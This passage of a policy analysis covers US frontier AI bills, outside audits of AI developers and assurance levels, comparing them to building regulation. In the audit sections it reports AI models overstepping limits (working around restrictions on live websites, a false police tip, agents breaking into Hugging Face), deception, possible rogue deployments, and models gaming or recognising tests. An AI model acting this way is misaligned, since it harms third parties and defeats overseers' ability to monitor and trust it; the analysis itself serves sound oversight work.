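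The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger leaves no time. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the application. If both took the full time allowed, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

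Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear constitutional claims. A federal district court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a standard that would leave officials considerable room for judgment.

When the Secretary could suspend a model depends on how courts read "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a distant disaster, so the Secretary could act against any model with a material chance of causing a catastrophe. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require evidence that the disaster could happen soon. Under that reading, the Secretary could not suspend a model if an IVO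 found its safeguards inadequate but saw no immediate danger, even if the developer refused to improve them.

The section would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers some protection from improvised or politically motivated bans.

An emergency order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would also cover later models they made by modifying the original or by training largely on its outputs. Someone who had already downloaded an open model and had no connection with its developer would probably not be bound, so an order could come too late for such a model.

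Violating an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day per violation, and up to ten years in prison for a person who did so wilfully. For most other violations, the maximum fine would be $1 million a day. That would take more than a fifth of the revenue of a company just above the top tier's revenue threshold, which earns about $4.6 million a day, but less than 1% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion a year.

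### A ceiling on state rules

The FRONTIER Act would bar states and cities from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing, or incident reporting. States could still pass general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate people who use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers under the federal law.

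The official summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this provision targets, but the bill doesn't define "new". If it means obligations created after the federal law passes, California could keep enforcing SB 53. If it means obligations that go beyond the federal ones, California could enforce only the parts of SB 53 that overlap with the federal law. SB 813 might survive under either reading, because its scheme is voluntary and places no obligation on developers.

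The ban protects every AI developer, including those that the federal rules mostly exempt. A company that had spent $900 million on AI over three years would not need a federal framework or audit, and no state could require either. A state could not tighten its audit rules after an AI disaster, whereas the city council in Moore could respond to its tornado by requiring stronger connections than Oklahoma did.

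### What changed between June and July

The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone version of part of the much larger Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as Baeza Garcia explains in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released the larger proposal as a discussion draft in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The June provisions in the table come from the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* by Trahan's office.

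| Provision | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | The new Under Secretary |
| Who must retain an IVO | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Only very large developers |
| Who checks compliance with the framework | A licensed IVO | A third party, with no licence needed |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None listed | Yes, from the Secretary of Commerce |
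| State laws overridden | Any that specifically target AI model development, for three years | Disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, with no end date |
| Money for the regulator | $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus fees | Fees to cover the cost of registration |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |

The July bill gives the government more power over a dangerous model but no dedicated funding to exercise that power. The June draft would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal salary scale allows. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary would have to judge every benchmark in every IVO's plan, write several sets of regulations in 180 days and review incident reports, with whatever staff Congress funded separately. A shortage of experts contributed to long delays at England's new building regulator.

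The override of state law became narrower but lost its three-year limit. That limit would have required Congress to decide whether the federal system worked before renewing the override. Under the July bill, the override stays in force until Congress repeals it, even if the Under Secretary never licenses an IVO.

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. In August Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic sponsors, sought a September committee session to amend it, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). He wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. LegiScan still listed the bill as pending in committee in early September. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee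 this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor* (2026). Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law in late November.

### A company's bill and a voluntary commitment

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

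The FRONTIER Act would also require an imminent catastrophic risk before the Secretary could act, but it would let the Secretary act first and defend the decision in court later. If the Secretary was wrong, a company could lose weeks of revenue before a judge heard its case. Under Anthropic's draft, the company would keep operating until the government persuaded a judge. This would protect developers from mistaken or politically motivated orders, but a dangerous model would also stay in use until then. The government might also struggle to prove its case, because the developer would hold much of the evidence.

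Dropping the licence would let more evaluators enter the market and avoid the delay before the first IVO could start work. But no agency would review an evaluator's methods in advance or remove an evaluator that did poor work. A developer could also pick the evaluator it expected to be most lenient, unless the law restricted the choice some other way.

Unlike SB 53, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed at the White House in September, calls for outside audits. But it is voluntary, gives no official the power to stop a release, and cannot override state law. A company that broke its promise would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the White House.

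### Federal standards and federal examiners

Some proposals would give the government a larger part in writing the standard. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework under which NIST would write measurable, risk-based safety standards with other agencies. Under the framework, developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets those standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the framework as principles for legislation, so many details that a bill would need are not yet settled.

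Cantwell's rule is the closest of these proposals to a certificate of occupancy, since a model stays off the market until it passes. Developers could not ignore the auditor as easily as an IVO whose report only recommends changes. But the rule would put more pressure on auditors to approve models quickly, and a shortage of auditors would delay every release, including updates that fix safety problems. NIST, which has so far published only voluntary advice on AI evaluation, would need to write standards specific enough for an auditor to pass or fail a model.

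*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short document from November that names no author, would have the government both write the standards and audit companies against them. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to agree on and publish a scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access, and review safeguards during each model's development. The document bases their role on that of federal bank examiners and nuclear plant inspectors.

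Federal examiners wouldn't depend on the companies they inspect for business, but they could still inspect badly, as public inspectors in Dade County and New Orleans did. Examiners who spend years inside one company might also come to share its view of which risks matter, though the government could rotate them between companies.

The hazard scale would be harder to write than its precedents suggest. The categories for nuclear facilities depend largely on how much radioactive material a site holds, which inspectors can measure. An AI hazard level would have to depend on evaluations of what a model can do, so the agencies would still need to decide how much effort testers must put in, how to score the results and where each level begins. Six months is a short time to make those decisions. The framework also does not specify who could stop a release if a company's safeguards fell short.

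Senators were discussing a different approach in September. A Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a possible *duty of care*, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking those steps. Stan adds in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

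A duty of care postpones the question of who writes the standard. Congress would require reasonable steps, and officials or judges would later decide which steps were reasonable. They would probably look at what other developers do and at any published standards, as courts often do in negligence cases. An industry standard could therefore shape the legal duty even if no legislature adopted it, which would give SAFA's founders another reason to write one early.

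State law is a major point of disagreement. The FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would all override some state rules. In September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders in favour of a federal minimum that states could exceed, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a House bill, would take that approach. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the bill on 19 November, when they were still seeking advice on its text. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes required safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

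## What AI audits have shown so far, and how a model differs from a building

Many of the bills in Congress rely on outside auditors, but few organisations have audited a frontier developer. Those audits took place by agreement with the company, which decided how much the auditors saw and usually had some control over what they published.

### Who has examined the developers

Until 2026, outside assessors mostly tested single models, often shortly before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Contracts were usually confidential, and companies sometimes didn't name the evaluators they used. A few testers had deeper access, including the British and American government institutes, which found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

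These tests had to be quick. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AISI published before February 2025, allows one to two weeks for automated tests, including time to write the report. Trials with human participants and attacks by experts can take several weeks.

In early 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator, assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally over one month. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR could not have determined this by testing released models alone. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models.

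METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. In October Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

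OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same kind of access in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The table compares three of the 2026 assessments. The sources for two of them are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

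| Assessment | People and time | What the assessors may examine | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | Internal data on test scores, computing and staffing; about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; some employees | May request redaction of confidential information, but not of a finding just because it is unfavourable |
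| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts | May request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another AI safety group, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits the company for doing this voluntarily but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

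Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of the report. But if an employee gives a warning that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently, Apollo can tell the public only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

The companies did not pay METR or Transluce for this work, but they gave both computing resources and gave Transluce equipment and desks. That removes the fear of losing a fee, which distorted the old audits in Gujarat. But the evaluators still need the company's permission to come back. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on each request for more access, although Transluce can publicly report what OpenAI refused. Goodfire's independence is less clear, because its assessment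 is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

The terms of outside reviews can improve quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a short review of part of the August report, that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions. Under METR's newer arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analyses, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

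These assessments have produced findings that a company might not have volunteered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks the company had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold. An outside reader can therefore disagree with a company about how its own rule applies, which is hard to do from published documents alone.

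### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, auditors accept more of the company's claims without checking them.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
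| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; test logs, decision records and staff from several departments | Hidden training runs; problems in areas the auditors did not sample |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise visits | Entirely new methods of evasion |

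Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, and AAL-3 would be very difficult.

As of December 2025, AI audits reached AAL-1 at best. An auditor at this level is like a building inspector who examines one house closely but relies on the builder's word about the rest of the development. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

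METR's work at Anthropic probably falls between these two levels. It lasted months and included interviews and computing data, as an AAL-2 audit would. But it addressed a single question, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. An AAL-2 audit would also repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the audited model is the one customers use.

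The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all gain from a larger market for audits. Like the home builders' nail tests, the paper is useful despite this interest, because others can check an auditor's access against the proposed levels. The cost estimates are harder to check, and the paper describes them as very uncertain.

### California's first year

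California's SB 53 requires no audit, so its effect depends heavily on what the state does with the documents and incident reports it receives. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind the law in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Acting too early could lock in rules that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. The state therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies the job of verifying it.

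In the year after the law passed, some hypothetical risks became documented ones. Models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. The Carnegie report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials still have to decide which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

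The "verify" half of the system is much less developed than the "trust" half. Carnegie's case for gathering evidence first is reasonable when nobody knows which rules work. But most of that evidence comes from the companies, and a state with few means of checking it could collect many reports without knowing how much to believe. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as auditing "on behalf of the companies that create them", so outside audits do not fully solve this problem.

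### Two cases of self-inspection

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after its own tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the model did not meet the company's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

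In this case a developer's own inspection stopped a release, which no official in California has the power to do. The company gave up a planned product in a competitive market, so its tests evidently had some influence. But outsiders can't tell how strict the standard was, or whether OpenAI had applied it equally to earlier models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its engineers may have fixed the underlying fault, or they may have trained the new model to do better on the tests that the unreleased one failed. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell from published alignment scores which of these happened. An outside auditor with access to the training records would have a better chance of finding out.

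The second case concerns detection. On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reports that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

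In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and a report in The Business Times.

Anthropic did look for these incidents and publish them, even though this did some harm to its reputation. But the company ran the test, held the logs and decided when to tell the police, who had no way of knowing that the tip came from an AI model. Requiring developers to review the logs of every test with live internet access within, say, a week would address the delay more directly than a deadline for reporting incidents, which doesn't help until someone notices them. An auditor could check a random sample of the logs.

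The two cases suggest that developers' own tests are worth having, but that a regulator should not rely on them alone. The cases can't show how often self-inspection works, because the public hears only about problems that a company finds and the company or a journalist then reveals.

### Tests that a model can learn or recognise

Designing a roof tie to pass a published load test makes the tie stronger, but training a model on published test questions may only teach it to answer those questions. If the test is for a dangerous ability, the developer could train the model to refuse the known questions without removing the ability.

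This affects how a standards body writes the test. It can keep some questions secret, as MLCommons does with half the prompts in its chatbot benchmark. Suppose a model would answer 60% of the questions on a dangerous subject, and its developer trains it to refuse the 100 that are public. The model then answers none of those but about 60 of another 100 that the developer has never seen, and an auditor who compares the two scores will notice the gap.

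Building codes don't offer much help with keeping test questions secret, because they tell builders everything in advance. American courts have also held that people must be able to read the law, which makes secret requirements awkward. A legislature could publish the method, the scoring and the threshold, and let the auditor keep only the questions secret, as a driving examiner announces the rules of the test but not the route.

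Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes auditing harder. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed this effect. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test may behave worse in ordinary use, and repeating the test would not reveal the difference.

A builder, unlike a house, can tell when an inspector is present. Surprise visits partly address this problem, as do outcome-based requirements, which apply after people move in. The equivalent for AI is to study what models do in real work. One claim Apollo is assessing at OpenAI is that models have not tried to undermine the company's controls during internal use. Auditors can check this claim against the records of that use, without staging a test that a model might recognise.

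### Changes before and after approval

A house stays much the same after its final inspection, but an AI product can change in a week even if the underlying model doesn't. A developer may rewrite the hidden instructions, loosen a filter or let the model use a new tool. Brundage and colleagues call this *configuration drift* and warn that parts of an audit's findings may become misleading within days or weeks.

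If a developer made 50 small changes in a year and each had an independent 2% chance of invalidating the audit, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

A major renovation can require a new certificate of occupancy for a building. Lawmakers who adopt an AI standard would similarly have to define which changes to a model require a new assessment, and auditors would have to watch for those changes. AISI suggests retesting after significant updates, such as new tools or further training for a specific field. It also suggests starting with quick automated tests and running slower, more expensive ones only if the results are worrying. That way, a developer wouldn't have to wait weeks for approval of every minor update.

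AISI would also retest a model when other people discover better ways to draw out its abilities. Such discoveries can make a model more dangerous after release, even if its developer changes nothing. Building codes offer little guidance on this, because a roof tie doesn't become weaker when somebody invents a new tool.

Inspection at the end also misses dangers that arise during development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining the finished model could not have caught this. Building inspectors avoid a similar problem by visiting while the frame is still exposed. A comparable AI rule would require assessments during major training runs and before a company starts using a model internally. Auditors would need to be on site already, since a developer is unlikely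 to halt a training run for weeks while it negotiates a contract.

### Findings that have to stay secret

Publishing a report on an AI model can create risks that a report of missing roof ties does not. It may reveal a method for bypassing the model's safeguards, or details that would help a competitor build a more powerful model. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

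METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them. That helps, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment. For example, the assessment found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and other researchers can't fully check that estimate without the redacted evidence.

Secrecy mainly affects auditing, but it also makes it harder for legislators to judge whether a standard works before they adopt it. Product evaluation for buildings offers a partial model, because officials who read an evaluation service's report know what kind of test it relies on and can ask for more evidence. An AI auditor could publish its conclusions and give the full report to a public body. In the Transluce pilot, the unredacted report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent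 of OpenAI's management but not a public body.

Attackers also target auditors who hold secrets. In a security update, METR (2026) described two incidents it considered near misses. In March, attackers stole a key METR used to run public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained anything sensitive. Still, a law that gives many small auditors deep access to frontier developers would have to set security requirements for the auditors too.

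### A handful of developers

American building departments inspect many thousands of sites, but only a few companies train frontier models, so inspecting each one closely is affordable. If a continuous audit cost $5 million a year, auditing the six companies that signed the White House accord would cost $30 million a year. For a company just above the revenue threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, $5 million is about a day's revenue.

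In other ways, the small number of companies makes all three functions harder. A few companies would hold much of the expertise needed to write the standard. They could also fight its adoption together, whereas builders, concrete producers and timber producers often oppose one another. Auditors would have very few possible clients, so an auditor that lost access to one company could lose much of its work.

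Experts also move between the companies and the bodies that oversee them. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge, and they don't prove that anyone's judgment changed. A rule that excluded everyone with ties to a developer might leave few qualified people. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about AI risk.

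Statistics don't help much with so few AI developers. The Florida loss studies could compare thousands of houses, and the Gujarat researchers could randomly assign 473 factories, but randomly dividing six developers into two groups would reveal little. The closest equivalent in building regulation is probably England's regulator for tall buildings, which oversees a small number of complex projects and has struggled to find enough specialists.

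### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles, but frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

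That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). So which company appears to be ahead depends on the setup, and GPT-6.2 Astra could pass or fail a standard with a 75% threshold if the standard didn't specify the setup.

The ICC's next residential code will take nearly two years from first committee hearings to publication. ARC-AGI-3 was released and a model reached the top score within that time. A standard that used this test to separate ordinary models from exceptional ones would have been out of date before its first edition came out. Tests for dangerous abilities may last longer, since ARC-AGI-3 measures puzzle solving, but there is no guarantee that they will.

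Some important things have no settled test. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody agrees on how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Even the pace of progress is hard to measure from inside a company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

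This is the most serious difference from buildings, and it affects writing and adopting standards more than auditing. Two laboratories that test the same roof joint will get similar answers. Building codes partly remedy the problem with a clause that lets an official accept an equivalent method between editions. Legislators could also set in law only the parts that change slowly. Rules on record-keeping, auditors' independence and access to models could probably last three years, while specialists replaced the tests every few months.

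### When a test is called a standard

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, object to comparing AI evaluations to standards. They point out that a standard in the usual sense is technical, rests on consensus among subject experts and typically has the approval of a recognised body. Many AI evaluations are technical but lack both the consensus and the approval. A company may design the test, run it on its own product and use the score in its marketing.

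Abdu and Jacobs argue that describing such tests as standards gives them an authority they haven't earned. A score looks objective even if the people who designed the test made a political choice about which harms to count and how much harm to accept. Power then moves from legislators and regulators to whoever writes the test, and from specialists in fields such as privacy or civil rights to specialists in AI. They note that OpenAI's safety work covers child safety, bias and election misinformation, which are not mainly questions of computer science.

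The history of the energy code supports them. When the ICC reclassified that code as a "standard" in 2021, the final vote moved from government officials to a committee, but the code's subject stayed the same. How much a buyer should pay now to save energy later was still just as much a policy question.

The best reply is that a standard can also bring policy choices into the open. Home builders could test a roof joint and report the force it resists, but whether to require clips above 200 pounds was a separate decision that officials could see and contest. Under an AI standard, evaluators could similarly measure how much a model helps a novice, and elected officials could decide how much help is too much. Without the measurement, those officials would have to rely on the developer's word. Evaluation can also lead to regulation instead of replacing it. A commenter on the forum post *Why AI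 Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluators' work often helped get existing rules passed, though the comment gives little evidence.

Abdu and Jacobs accept that standards and evaluations have long been intertwined in other technical fields, and they do not ask governments to stop testing. Their objection is strongest against SB 53, under which the developer chooses both the test and the result that counts as too dangerous. It would be much weaker against a law that set the threshold itself and left only the measurement to specialists. Even then, someone would have to decide which dangers to measure, and a danger that no test covers may never come to a vote.

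## Ways to divide writing, adopting and auditing, compared

Suppose Congress bans companies from releasing any model that gives a novice meaningful help in making a dangerous pathogen. Few people would object, but nobody could enforce the ban until someone defined "meaningful help" and chose a way to measure it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that even tests of biological capability lack agreed methods.

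Suppose a model fails a standard if novices who use it are at least twice as likely to complete a harmless stand-in task as novices who don't. In January, a new model raises the success rate from 15% to 27%, or 1.8 times the rate without it, so it passes and goes on sale. In April, a researcher finds a better way to prompt the model, and a repeat of the trial gives 36%, or 2.4 times the rate without it. The choice of design affects who must decide whether to withdraw the model and who must answer for the January result.

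The table shows who would do each job under five designs. The designs' advocates have left several points open, so some entries are based on the most natural reading of a proposal.

| | Government agency | Supervised industry body | Licensed auditors | Building-code pattern | Separate funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The agency | The body's board, if a public supervisor approves | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements; auditors propose tests | An open standards body drafts; government adopts | Specification writers who take no industry money |
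| Who can change it, and how fast | The agency, usually after months of public comment | The board, once the supervisor approves | Auditors can update their tests quickly; minimum requirements need new regulations | The standards body in each edition, then the government | The same writers, on no set timetable |
| Who runs the trial | Agency staff or an independent auditor | The body's staff | An auditor the developer picks | An auditor separate from the writers | Public-interest research institutions |
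| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Industry, perhaps through a levy on computing | The developer | The developer, through a fee | Developers pay for shared tools; unsettled for trials |
| Who can halt release | The agency, if Congress allows it | The body before release, the supervisor afterwards | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | A public official | Not specified |
| Who answers for a wrong result | The agency, to Congress and the courts | The body, to its supervisor | The auditor, which can lose its licence | The auditor, and the official who relied on it | Not specified |

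### A government agency writes and enforces

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, asked Senate leaders to let the government set binding safety standards for advanced AI. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they argue that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow, and that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They also want mandatory, independent audits, but don't name an agency or say whether its own staff should run the tests.

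Khan makes a practical case for using government staff. Private assessors are useful when there are too many assessments for the government, as in the federal programme that clears cloud services for official use. With about five frontier developers to assess, a public team might start sooner and would not depend on their fees. It could also use classified knowledge of biological weapons to design the trial. CAISI already tests models in classified settings, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), though only under voluntary agreements.

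Government control carries a political risk. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model days after launch. Anthropic disputed the danger and said officials had shown it almost none of their evidence. The government lifted the restriction after informal negotiations. Whoever was right, this power lets an administration punish a company it dislikes or spare one it favours. A published limit and a right of appeal would make both harder. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that establishing CAISI in law would also partly protect it from political influence. But a company can't easily contest a secret rule. A week before the letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other advocates asked President Trump to publish the government's confidential framework for reviewing frontier models.

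Staffing is a separate problem. In June OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, but that developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed a legal deadline. Khan objects that such a review binds developers only if CAISI has the staff to finish it. Suppose a pathogen trial takes six weeks and CAISI can run two at a time, or about 17 a year. If developers submitted 26 models, nine could be released untested.

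OpenAI wants the deadline so that a shortage of staff or computers at CAISI can't hold up a model indefinitely. England's long queue for approval of tall buildings shows that this is a real danger. Khan suggests giving a late evaluation a time-limited extension instead of allowing the model to be released automatically. That seems better, partly because it gives developers a reason to lobby for CAISI's budget, whereas automatic release lets them benefit when CAISI is short of staff.

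OpenAI would not let CAISI block a release, even if CAISI finished on time. In the invented case, the developer could keep selling the model in April as long as it published CAISI's finding and its own response. Khan thinks this would work for most risks but is weakest for catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. Anthropic's June framework would have let the government block or reverse a deployment.

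### An industry-funded body under a public supervisor

In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that developers submit models to an industry-funded body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how such a body might operate. Technical staff would write the tests, and separate enforcement staff would run them. A government agency would have to approve every rule. It could also order the body to write a rule by a deadline, and impose its own if the result was inadequate. Under its founders' plan, SAFA would have no such supervisor.

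The main reason to make the body private is that it could hire people an agency can't. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year and doubts Congress would ever let civil servants earn that. A levy on companies that sell computing power would cover the cost, and those companies would pass the levy on to their customers. No single developer could weaken the body by withholding dues.

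In April, the body could order more tests or closer monitoring of the model, while the supervisor would decide whether to suspend it. The developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court.

Cato objects to giving one private organisation the power to write rules, investigate, judge disputes and punish. Courts have let private bodies help regulate only when public officials keep the final say. A federal appeals court found that FINRA, the private regulator of brokers that Hassabis wants to imitate, probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the case. WLF (2026), a legal foundation, goes further and argues that FINRA exercises executive power outside the structure the Constitution requires.

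Thomas's answer is the supervisor, which would approve the rules, hear appeals and be able to enforce the rules itself. But Cato points out that each of these checks adds the delay that a private body was supposed to avoid. After experience had exposed gaps in brokers' self-regulation, Congress gave the Commission much more control over it in 1975, and the private regulators came to work more like arms of the government.

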